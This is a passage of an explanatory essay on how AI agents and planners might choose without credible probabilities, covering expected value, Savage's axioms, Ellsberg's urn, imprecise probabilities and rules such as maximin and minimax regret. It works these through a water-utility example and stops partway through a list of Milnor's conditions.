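# How AI agents could plan without credible probabilities: robust decision making, scenario discovery, info-gap theory and satisficing

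## Planning when no probability can be justified

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision analysis for choices where nobody can justify probabilities for the possible outcomes. It developed around long-term public planning, such as for flood walls, reservoirs and climate policy. Its methods compare plans across many possible futures and tend to favour one that does well enough in most of them over one that does best on average. AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out their own actions towards a goal, can face the same difficulty in conditions unlike those that produced their training data. These methods depart from the usual account of rational choice, which starts with expected value.

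### Expected value and its weights

Suppose a water utility has to secure its supply for the next few decades. It can carry out small works (mending leaks, laying a few new pipes), build a reservoir, or build a desalination plant. Each plan's results depend on the climate, and the utility considers four futures. A future is a complete description of how the uncertain factors could turn out, which decision theorists call a state of the world. The scores below are invented and show each plan's benefits minus its costs.

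| Plan | Wet | Moderate | Dry | Very dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small works | 100 | 80 | 30 | −60 |
| Reservoir | 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Desalination | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Small works cost little and score highest if the rain keeps falling, but they leave the town short of water in a very dry future. Desalination does not depend on rain, so it scores the same in every future.

The expected value of a plan is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For outcomes v₁ to vₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. If hydrologists put the chances of the four futures at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, small works have an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × (−60) = 64. The reservoir's is 62 and desalination's is 40, so the utility should choose small works. If ten percentage points move from the dry future to the very dry one, the reservoir's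 expected value falls to 57 and that of small works to 55, so the reservoir becomes the better choice. With 60 percent on the very dry future, 20 on the dry one and 10 on each of the others, desalination has a higher expected value than either.

So each of the three plans is the right choice under some set of weights. An insurer can get its weights by counting claims, and over thousands of similar policies good and bad luck largely cancel out, so its results end up close to the average it calculated. The utility builds only once and has to get its weights from another source.

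### From risk to ignorance

Economists trace the problem to Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and used "uncertainty" for the rest. He separated the two by the basis for the probability judgment. The chance of throwing a six follows from the make-up of the die, and the chance that a house will burn down comes from counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory has neither basis, because too few past decisions resemble his closely enough to tabulate. He can only make an estimate, and Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such an estimate is correct.

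Knight's distinction was less sharp than this suggests. He saw every gradation between a well-sorted class of fire risks and a unique act of judgment. He also observed that the manufacturer assigns a degree of confidence to his own estimate and acts on it, and he conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference in an isolated decision. A defender of expected value can therefore reply that someone who has to act can always adopt a best-guess prior, a single probability distribution chosen on judgment when the evidence does not determine one.

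Decision theorists know this division best from a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, it leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, those probabilities are "completely unknown", or even meaningless. Later work on deep uncertainty tries to draw finer distinctions, as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?*. Usage still varies. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted human decisions, uses "ambiguity" where the probabilities are unknown but knowable, and "uncertainty" only where nobody knows, or could know, even the possible states and their consequences.

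The most influential finer scale comes from *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who use computer models to advise governments. The scale begins with determinism, an unattainable ideal of complete knowledge. The next level is statistical uncertainty, which a probability distribution describes adequately; the measurement error of a river gauge is an example. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can set out a range of possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to give any of them a probability. The utility is in this position if its hydrologists will describe the four climates but decline to assign them probabilities. Under recognised ignorance, analysts know that they do not understand how the system works, and even their scenarios have a weak basis. The last level is total ignorance, in which people are unaware of how little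 they know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest another level, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for evidence that supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure.

The term "deep uncertainty" covers the lower end of such scales. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives a widely used definition: analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. But people can disagree about values while agreeing on all the probabilities, so a narrower definition is more useful here. In this narrower sense, deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system or the probabilities of its possible futures. A planning board can therefore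 face deep uncertainty even when each member has a confident forecast, if those forecasts differ.

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the futures in question. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, illustrate the opposite case with a roulette player who has only ever heard of European wheels, which have pockets numbered 0 to 36. She sits down at an American table, where the wheel has an extra pocket marked 00. She may give each of her 37 pockets a probability of 1/37, but these add up to one and leave nothing for 00. Unlike her, a second player who knows about both wheels but wrongly believes this one is European has considered 00, and can correct her probabilities once she looks at the wheel.

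Standard decision theory does not cover possibilities that the decision maker has not thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the theory as a study of choice among "known unknowns", because it starts from the decision maker's own list of possible states. Planners can lengthen the list by searching for neglected possibilities, but they cannot show that it is complete.

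### Why past data may give no usable distribution

Much research on AI agents that use software tools concerns uncertainty that an agent can resolve by asking someone, such as which of two flights its user wants to book. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes methods that estimate how unsure an agent is, for instance about what its user meant, and use the estimate to decide whether it should act or ask for clarification. But nobody can tell the utility how much rain will fall in 2060, and the natural substitute is the record of past rain. Walker and colleagues note that a purely statistical treatment then assumes that the model describes the system reasonably well and that the data represent the circumstances in which planners will use the model. These assumptions can fail in several ways.

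There may be too few cases to justify a probability. Suppose the utility has sixty years of records and has never seen a drought of the worst kind. If such a drought has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of sixty years without one is about 30 percent. If the true chance is 1 in 200, the figure is about 74 percent. The record therefore favours the lower chance by only about two and a half to one, although the town would run short four times as often under the higher one. Knight's manufacturer is worse off, because he has hardly any cases. He could enlarge his sample by counting every factory extension in the country, but the added cases would resemble his own less, and Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on a figure reached that way.

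A long record is of little help if the process behind it is changing. Walker and colleagues borrow an example about birth weights. A statistician could draw up an exact distribution from the weights of every baby born in Washington, D.C. in 2000. Someone writing in 2003 could not know the distribution for 2020 as exactly, however many births the city had on file, because nobody could be sure that the population and its health would stay the same. River flows in a warming climate pose the same problem. The utility may know precisely how often its river ran low in the twentieth century but have little idea how often it will do so in the mid-twenty-first.

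Planners who cannot extrapolate from the record turn to models of the underlying mechanism, and the models may disagree. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to decide how to reinforce London's river walls for the coming century. It risked flooding historic districts if the walls were too low and wasting billions of pounds if they were too high. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* explains that general circulation models, which simulate the global climate, could not effectively guide this decision because they do not reliably predict local conditions, and even their global predictions are substantially uncertain over so long a period. Averaging several models does not solve the problem, because planners must still choose a weight for each one. Averaging also assumes that at least one model is roughly right, whereas Walker and colleagues allow for the possibility that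 none is.

The environment may also react to the plan. Most forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France left out low-cost airlines and the way ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted. Earlier ferry fares could not have shown how operators would respond, because there had been no tunnel to compete with.

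An AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer could face this difficulty every working day. Suppose it learns from past negotiations that suppliers accept an opening offer of 10 percent below list price seven times out of ten. That figure accurately describes how suppliers treated human buyers, who made such offers only occasionally. Once the agent makes the offer every time, suppliers notice the pattern and raise their list prices, or instruct their own agents to refuse. The agent is now in what Luce and Raiffa call a game, where the uncertainty comes entirely from the other players' unknown decisions. An expected-value calculation can in principle allow for such reactions by giving each plan its own set of probabilities, but past data don't contain those probabilities for a plan that nobody has tried.

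More data fixes only the shortage of cases, so it matters which of these problems a planner has. Adding old decades to a river record can make a forecast worse if the climate has changed since then. Research on the mechanism can bring rival models closer together, though Walker and colleagues warn that new knowledge sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing unsuspected complications. The buying agent could learn about its suppliers by making a few trial offers, but the suppliers would also learn how it bargains. A utility may have all these problems at once if its customers start to use more water as soon as they see a full reservoir.

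### Terms for comparing plans without weights

No plan in the payoff table has the highest payoff in every column. This is normal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the remark that problems with a rule that is best in every state are "rare and uninteresting". Without weights, the utility therefore needs other ways to compare its plans, and researchers use a small set of concepts to do this.

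Regret measures how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. In the very dry future, desalination scores highest, at 40, so the reservoir has a regret of 30 and small works a regret of 100. In the wet future, small works score highest, at 100, and desalination has a regret of 60. Regret depends on which plans are being compared, so if the utility thought of a better plan, the regret of the existing ones could rise even though their scores had not changed.

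A performance threshold is the lowest outcome that counts as good enough. If the utility needs a score of at least 50, small works meet the threshold in the wet and moderate futures, the reservoir meets it in those two and the dry one, and desalination never does. If the threshold is 40, desalination meets it in every future. Whoever sets the threshold therefore strongly influences which option is chosen.

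Satisficing means seeking an outcome that meets such a threshold instead of the best outcome. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives a version of the usual example, in which a shopper wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound. She looks at the apples one at a time and buys the first that meets her criteria, which saves her the time of looking for a better one. The paper points out that this justification weakens as the stakes rise, since choosing an orchard deserves more than a few seconds. A water utility therefore needs a different reason to satisfice.

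The last concept, the credal set, is for people who know something about the odds but not enough to choose a single probability distribution. It is a set of distributions used together to represent their belief. Suppose the hydrologists are content with 40 percent for the wet future and 30 percent for the moderate one, but will only say that the very dry future has a probability between 5 and 25 percent, with the dry future taking the remainder. As the probability of the very dry future rises across that range, the expected value of small works falls from 68.5 to 50.5, and that of the reservoir falls from 64.5 to 54.5. The two are equal at 15 percent. Desalination stays at 40, below both, across the whole range. The hydrologists' partial knowledge is therefore enough to reject desalination, but not to choose between small works and the reservoir.

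Under true scenario uncertainty, the utility does not have even that range. It can fill in every score in the table but still has no credible probabilities for the futures in its columns. An AI agent could be in the same position. What should it do when it can list the possible futures but cannot credibly weight them?

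## The argument over maximising expected value on a best guess

The orthodox view is that an agent should assign probabilities even when the evidence doesn't settle them. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't fix the probability of every relevant contingency. He still advises using expected value and says to "do your best with probabilities and values", in a passage from his book *Climate Matters* that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. A water planner who followed this advice would adopt a best-guess prior.

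### Why keep expected value

Maximising expected value takes unlikely disasters into account. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, compares them to a house fire, which probably won't happen but would be bad enough to justify buying an extinguisher. Weighting a disaster by its probability also stops it from automatically outweighing everything else. A one in a hundred chance of a climate catastrophe that kills billions amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, and Broome points out that the climate change already likely to happen will kill about as many. Someone who refuses to use probabilities has no obvious way to make that comparison.

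Planners can also build caution into the calculation without giving up the theory. Modern versions average utilities, which measure how much the chooser wants each outcome, instead of raw scores. Suppose the planners give the wet, moderate, dry and very dry futures probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05. Small works then have an expected value of 73.5, against 65.5 for the reservoir. If the planners dread a water shortage and count it four times as heavily, the score for small works in the very dry future drops from −60 to −240. Their expected value falls to 64.5, and the reservoir wins. But the result still depends on the probabilities. If one percentage point moves from the very dry future to the dry one, small works lead again, by 67.2 to 66.0.

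The deeper defence appeals to axioms. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, Broome (2012) holds that the axioms behind expected utility apply even where there are no objective probabilities.

### What Savage's axioms prove

The best-known axioms for that case come from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published them in 1954. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe his starting materials: a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts that assign a consequence to each state, and one person's preferences among the acts. States and acts correspond to futures and plans in the water example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* puts the number of axioms at six when there are finitely many consequences. In words, they are:

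1. The person can rank any two plans, and the ranking is transitive: if she ranks one plan at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
2. When she compares two plans, she ignores the futures in which they have the same result. This is the sure-thing principle.
3. Her ranking of outcomes does not depend on the future in which they occur.
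4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize does not change her mind.
5. She prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. It is possible to divide the futures so finely that changing a plan's result within any one division never reverses a strict preference.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions ranks plans as if by expected utility. If a plan leads to outcome x₁ in one set of futures E₁, to x₂ in another set E₂, and so on, its expected utility is p(E₁)u(x₁) + … + p(Eₙ)u(xₙ). The person's preferences determine the probabilities p and the utilities u. So someone who denies having probabilities must either violate one of the conditions or act as if she had probabilities.

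Some of the axioms are very demanding. The eight different scores in the payoff table can be assigned to the four futures in 4,096 ways, and the first axiom requires the planners to rank every pair of these combinations, though only three are plans that anyone can carry out. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) makes the general point that conceivable acts vastly outnumber available ones, and concludes that giving up a complete ranking may do less harm than economists assume. The sixth axiom fails for a table with only four futures. Theorists can repair this by adding a long series of imaginary coin tosses to each future, but *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a forum post, objects that such a condition describes how the world is built and cannot be a norm of rational conduct.

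The theorem also doesn't show that the probabilities are any good. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* describes a person who satisfies such axioms as evaluating acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility", and she could do that with very poor beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues mention someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless. No medical evidence will change his mind, because updating can't raise a probability of zero, yet he violates none of Savage's axioms. They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a malevolent person can satisfy by being equally cruel to everyone.

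Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", where the chooser can work out in advance how she would respond to every piece of information that might reach her. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to begin with gut feelings, trace their implications, and revise them until they were consistent. Savage did this himself when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of his choices conflicted. A prior that has survived this process deserves some respect. Nobody can complete the process in a large world, and Binmore likens those who apply the theory there to people who use flat geometry for triangles that span the globe. He does not object to using a prior that has worked well in similar cases.

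The planning problem is much larger than the small world its four-column table suggests. To treat it as a small world, the planners would have to foresee every later discovery about rainfall, population and the cost of desalination, and decide now how they would interpret each.

### The case against relying on one guess

The argument against a best guess has three premises. The evidence allows many probability distributions, those distributions favour different plans, and a plan that is best under one distribution can be very bad under another. Mogensen and Thorstad find this worry behind much of the enthusiasm for robustness in work on deep uncertainty. Suppose three hydrologists have studied the same records and each proposes a distribution. The plans then have these expected values:

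| Weights (wet, moderate, dry, very dry) | Small works | Reservoir | Desalination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05 | **73.5** | 65.5 | 40 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 25 | **49** | 40 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | −28 | 26 | **40** |

Planners who trust the optimistic hydrologist and build small works will do 8 points better than with the reservoir if she is right, but 68 points worse than with desalination if the pessimist is right.

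A defender of expected value can answer that unsure planners should average all three hydrologists rather than pick one. Equal weights give small works 23.5, the reservoir 46.8 and desalination 40. The reservoir stays ahead unless the optimist gets more than about 83 percent of the weight or the pessimist more than about 55 percent, with the other two splitting the rest equally. This reply weakens the example a good deal, because a best guess that already reflects the disagreement will often avoid the plan that does terribly when one expert is wrong.

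But it works only if the planners can defend the probabilities. Equal probabilities depend on how the planners happen to describe the problem, so they aren't neutral. If each of the four futures gets the same probability, the reservoir wins with an expected score of 52.5. If the planners split the very dry future into three grades of severity with identical scores and give all six futures the same probability, very dry conditions get half the total, and desalination beats the reservoir 40 to 38.3, even though nothing about the climate has changed.

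Gilboa and colleagues think an arbitrary number is a poor basis for an important decision. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, with no known probability for either. The official will face bereaved parents whatever the decision. The official could pick a prior and calculate, and the choice would satisfy Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and colleagues deny that this would be rational, because they think beliefs must be supported by evidence as well as consistent with each other.

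### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg devised a case in which caution about unknown probabilities breaks the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays, say, $100 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | $100 | 0 |
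| Not-Red | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| Not-Blue | $100 | 0 | $100 |

Many people prefer Red to Blue, and also prefer Not-Red to Not-Blue. No single distribution can explain both preferences. Let b be the probability of drawing blue. Red wins with probability 1/3, so preferring it to Blue implies that b is less than 1/3. Not-Red wins with probability 2/3 and Not-Blue with probability 1 − b, so preferring Not-Red implies that b is greater than 1/3.

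The sure-thing principle rules out this pattern. Red and Blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, so the payoff on yellow should not affect the choice between them. Changing both bets to pay $100 on yellow turns Red into Not-Blue and Blue into Not-Red. Anyone who prefers Red to Blue should therefore also prefer Not-Blue to Not-Red.

A more cautious utility function does not explain these choices. Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $100 to nothing and maximises expected utility will choose the bet she thinks more likely to win, however much she dislikes risk. These people dislike not knowing the chance of winning. The proportion of blue balls could be anything from zero to two thirds, so Blue could have no chance, while Red has exactly one in three. Not-Blue could have a chance as low as one in three, while Not-Red has exactly two in three. Someone who judges each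 bet by its lowest possible chance of winning will choose as Ellsberg described.

Savage's followers regard the pattern as a mistake that people should correct once they see it. Recent evidence suggests that it is neither universal nor negligible. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states. As in the urn, one state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. The subjects were about as consistent with expected utility as people in an otherwise identical experiment who knew all the probabilities. Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over many choices, so the researchers measured how much of the budget each person would have to be wasting for a theory to fit. With less than a tenth of the budget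 wasted, expected utility fitted 28.6 percent of subjects, and a looser condition that also allows for beliefs with several distributions fitted 68.2 percent. Part of that gap arises because the looser condition is easier to meet. When the researchers compared two specific models, the one with several distributions did better for 42.9 percent of subjects and the one with a single distribution did better for 44.8 percent. The experiment doesn't test whether the cautious subjects are being unreasonable.

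### Elga's pair of bets

A credal set, or a range of probabilities, naturally describes the beliefs of people who don't know the proportions in the urn. The best-known argument against such beliefs is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), where a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Giving a range such as 10 to 80 percent for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems more honest than giving any single figure. Elga argues that nobody has given an acceptable account of how such a range should guide action.

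Suppose a woman gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10 to 80 percent. She cares only about money, and she knows that she will get two offers in quick succession, with no new information in between. Bet A loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of rain, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p on average, which is positive when p is below 60 percent. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 40 percent. Her range extends to both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule lets her decline either bet. But the bets combine as follows:

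| Choice | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If she declines both, she passes up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single probability for rain would never decline both, because declining A requires a probability of at least 60 percent and declining B requires one of at most 40 percent.

Elga considers several repairs. The woman could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45 percent, and accept both bets. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is as precise as the probability she wanted to avoid. Her range could shrink to 60 to 80 percent once she declines A, which would lead her to accept B, but then declining a bet would change how likely she thinks rain is. Or she could decline A and plan to accept B. Elga objects that B has the same monetary consequences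 whether or not she was offered A. Since she cares only about money, he sees no reason why refusing A should oblige her to accept B.

Several philosophers dispute the standards Elga sets for sequences of choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established the principle of sequential choice on which his case depends. In July 2026, commenters on a forum post about Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, took up the debate again. One proposed that the woman should accept A at once, because she can end up with neither bet only if she declines it. This is not decisive, because she might then decline B and lose $10 if it rains, which is worse than having declined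 both. Another commenter made the more promising suggestion that she should judge the two bets together, since she knows that B is coming. Accepting both is better than accepting neither whatever the weather, so she can rule out accepting neither before the first offer.

She then has to stick to her decision when the second offer comes. An AI agent that fixes its whole plan before acting could do this easily. An agent that reconsiders at every step, looking only at future outcomes, is still exposed to Elga's problem.

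### Imprecise beliefs and unawareness

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) gives a more recent defence of imprecision, which concerns what a person should believe rather than how she should bet. He takes a degree of belief to be a judgment of how plausible something is, which need not match the odds she would accept or the probabilities that Savage's theorem would derive from her choices. His main example is whether a campaign to pause AI development would reduce or increase the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also give an advantage to less careful developers. After weighing such considerations, someone may be unable to say which effect is more likely.

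This differs from thinking the two are equally likely. Suppose she gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter for a pause, and the number then grows to 40,000. If she had thought the odds exactly even, this slight extra evidence should tip her in favour of the campaign. DiGiovanni argues that it may reasonably leave her as undecided as before. A best guess of 50 percent therefore misdescribes her state of mind, even if she would give that number if pressed.

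He also rejects the proposal to average the distributions in a credal set, because there is often no privileged way to do it. Suppose the planners calculate the probability of a very dry future by multiplying the chance that emissions stay high by the chance that high emissions bring severe drought. If each chance lies between 20 and 80 percent, the product lies between 4 and 64 percent, and the midpoint of that range is 34 percent. If they instead multiply the midpoints of the two original ranges, they get 25 percent.

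The strongest evidence on the other side is that precise forecasts can work. The best forecasters of geopolitical events do significantly better than chance, even though the subject is so uncertain that anyone might prefer to give ranges. DiGiovanni accepts this but doubts how far the skill carries over to unprecedented events in the far future, where nobody has a track record. His doubt has less force for a water planner, who can check forecasts of next year's rainfall, though success over one year is little evidence that forecasts for 2060 will be accurate.

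Another argument for imprecision is that modesty requires it. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, sometimes have to be certain that they will solve a problem that no method seems likely to get right. *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* argues that this problem does not straightforwardly apply to people who represent their beliefs as sets of probability distributions.

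Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people already accept some imprecision, since they would laugh at a friend who put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. The remaining dispute is over how much imprecision a given case calls for. The hydrologists' range of 5 to 25 percent for the very dry future did not settle the choice between small works and the reservoir. A range of 16 to 25 percent would also be imprecise, but it would settle the choice, because the reservoir is the better option at every probability in that range.

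Unawareness makes the problem worse, because planners cannot give even a range of probabilities to a possibility that has not occurred to them. Some writers conclude that a person who cares impartially about all the consequences of her actions, including those she cannot imagine, has no justification for preferring any action to another. The forum post on Elga's paper dismisses this argument because it relies on unsharp probabilities. The conclusion also has less bearing on limited goals, such as personal safety. DiGiovanni observes that no plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. Theorists also disagree about how much standard theory must change to account for unawareness. Binmore thinks that when something unforeseen happens, a person may have to rethink her beliefs from scratch instead of updating them by rule. Mogensen and Thorstad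 cite Richard Bradley's argument that unawareness requires only trivial changes to the Bayesian norms for beliefs at a given time.

### What each side has to concede

Broome admits that the case for expected utility, which rests on defending its axioms one at a time, is "not incontrovertible", though he believes the theory is nearer the truth than its rivals. Elga's conclusion gives planners limited help, because he requires a single sharp distribution but allows that the same evidence may permit several. One planner could therefore use the optimist's weights and build small works while another used the pessimist's and built a desalination plant, and both could be rational. On some questions, then, maximising expected value on a best guess turns an arbitrary choice of numbers into a firm recommendation.

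Critics of maximising expected value on a best guess have to reject part of Savage's axioms, usually the requirement that all options can be ranked or the sure-thing principle. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, are glad to drop the complete ranking. They argue that an AI assistant which assumes people can rank everything will treat someone torn between incomparable options as irrational. Gilboa and colleagues have more reservations. Falling back on a default, such as not going to war, favours the status quo, and preparing for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle, which they find highly plausible. They conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

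Critics also have to use arbitrary numbers. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a probability range are partly arbitrary, and claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a point. But where the range ends can affect which option is chosen. With the top of the hydrologists' range at 25 percent, the planners need a further rule to choose between the reservoir and small works, whereas if the hydrologists lowered it to 14 percent, small works would be better than the reservoir at every probability in the range.

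## Rules for choosing without probabilities, and why they disagree

Planners who won't assign probabilities to possible futures can still rank their plans, because several rules require only each plan's payoff in each future. Statisticians and economists worked out most of these rules around 1950. The rules often lead to different choices from the same payoffs, and each has some property that looks like a mistake.

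### What each rule picks

Write v(a, s) for the score of plan a in future s, and n for the number of futures.

Equal weighting, or Laplace's rule, picks the plan with the highest average score, (1/n) Σₛ v(a, s). It rests on the principle of indifference, under which people with no reason to think one future more likely than another should give every future the same probability. The rule therefore maximizes expected value, with equal probabilities as the best guess.

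Maximin picks the plan whose worst score, minₛ v(a, s), is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it, as Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) note in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Every plan in the water example has its lowest score in the very dry future, so maximin picks whichever plan does best there and ignores the other three columns. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, thinks such caution absurd. He imagines finding a plastic bag in a park. A friend who knows nothing more about it offers the finder a million pounds, unless the bag holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the finder owes a penny. A finder who follows maximin would refuse. The example is persuasive partly because everyone is confident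 that the bag holds no such thing, which is a judgment of probability. But even without that confidence, it is hard to defend a rule that refuses to risk a penny for a chance at a million pounds.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a compromise that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The planners choose one weight β between 0 and 1, give it to each plan's best score, and give 1 − β to its worst, so that plan a is worth β maxₛ v(a, s) + (1 − β) minₛ v(a, s). This value is 160β − 60 for small works, 60β + 10 for the reservoir, and 40 for desalination. Desalination has the highest value when β is below 0.5, the reservoir when β is between 0.5 and 0.7, and small works when β is above 0.7.

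Minimax regret comes from Savage, whose axioms support expected utility. It picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret of plan a is maxₛ [max_b v(b, s) − v(a, s)], where b ranges over the available plans.

Threshold counting picks the plan that reaches a performance threshold t in the most futures. Here are the results of all these rules, with the winner in bold:

| Rule | Small works | Reservoir | Desalination |
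|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (average score) | 37.5 | **52.5** | 40 |
| Maximin (worst score) | −60 | 10 | **40** |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.4 | 4 | 34 | **40** |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.6 | 36 | **46** | 40 |
| Hurwicz, β = 0.8 | **68** | 58 | 40 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 100 | **30** | 60 |
| Futures scoring at least 35 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Futures scoring at least 50 | 2 | **3** | 0 |
| Futures scoring at least 75 | **2** | 0 | 0 |

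*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) gives another example with as much disagreement as the water table. It compares four stocks across three economic scenarios. Five rules rank the stocks in five different orders, and every stock comes first under at least one rule.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. The two rules agree only in special cases, such as when the best available score is the same in every future, because regret is then a fixed number minus the score. In the table for the water example, the best score falls from 100 in the wet future to 40 in the very dry one. Minimax regret counts against desalination the 100 that the town could have had if the rain had kept falling, and maximin does not. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend the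 regret rule to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

### Changing the description of the problem

Under equal weighting, the choice can change when planners divide one future into several, as it did when they split the very dry future into three grades. Denœux gives an example in which an investor splits one economic scenario in two according to whether there is life on Mars. The split doesn't affect any payoff, but it changes which stock has the highest average. If the investor then learns that Mars is lifeless and merges the two halves again, the recommendation changes back. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret avoid this problem because repeating a column doesn't change any option's best score, worst score or largest regret.

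Minimax regret depends instead on the list of plans. Suppose an engineer proposes a large drought scheme that would score −20, −10, 20 and 80 in the four futures. It raises the best available score in the very dry future from 40 to 80, so the regrets become:

| Plan | Wet | Moderate | Dry | Very dry | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small works | 0 | 0 | 30 | 140 | 140 |
| Reservoir | 30 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
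| Desalination | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | **60** |
| Drought scheme | 120 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 120 |

The utility should now choose desalination over the reservoir, although it rejects the drought scheme and nothing else has changed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any plan that is cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds an option with suitable costs. Each of the utility's plans is best in some future, so an interested party could get any of them chosen. To favour small works, for instance, it could propose a scheme that scores 200 in the wet future and −100 in the others.

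A defender can reply that the drought scheme is a real opportunity, and that turning it down makes a very dry future more regrettable. That is a fair answer if the scheme is feasible, but it also means the utility can't trust its ranking until it has listed every feasible plan.

Maximin has a different weakness. Suppose the government promises the town a grant worth 60 points if the climate turns very dry, whatever the utility has built. The reservoir's worst score is now 60, in the very dry future, and desalination's is still 40, so maximin switches to the reservoir. Yet the grant doesn't change the differences between the plans in any future. Regrets stay the same, and every average rises by 15 points. Someone who cares most about avoiding disaster may still think the switch sensible, because the grant has made the very dry future less disastrous.

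### Milnor's conditions

The mathematician John Milnor studied these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951) by asking which general conditions each one satisfies. Six of his conditions are enough to produce a conflict:

1. The rule ranks every pair of plans, and the ranking is transitive.
2. The names and order of the plans and futures make no difference (symmetry).
3. A plan that scores higher than another in every future ranks above it (domination).
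4. Adding a plan to the list does not change how the others rank against each other (row adjunction).
5. Adding a copy of an existing future does not change the ranking (column duplication).
6. Adding the same amount to every plan's score in one future does not change the ranking (column linearity).

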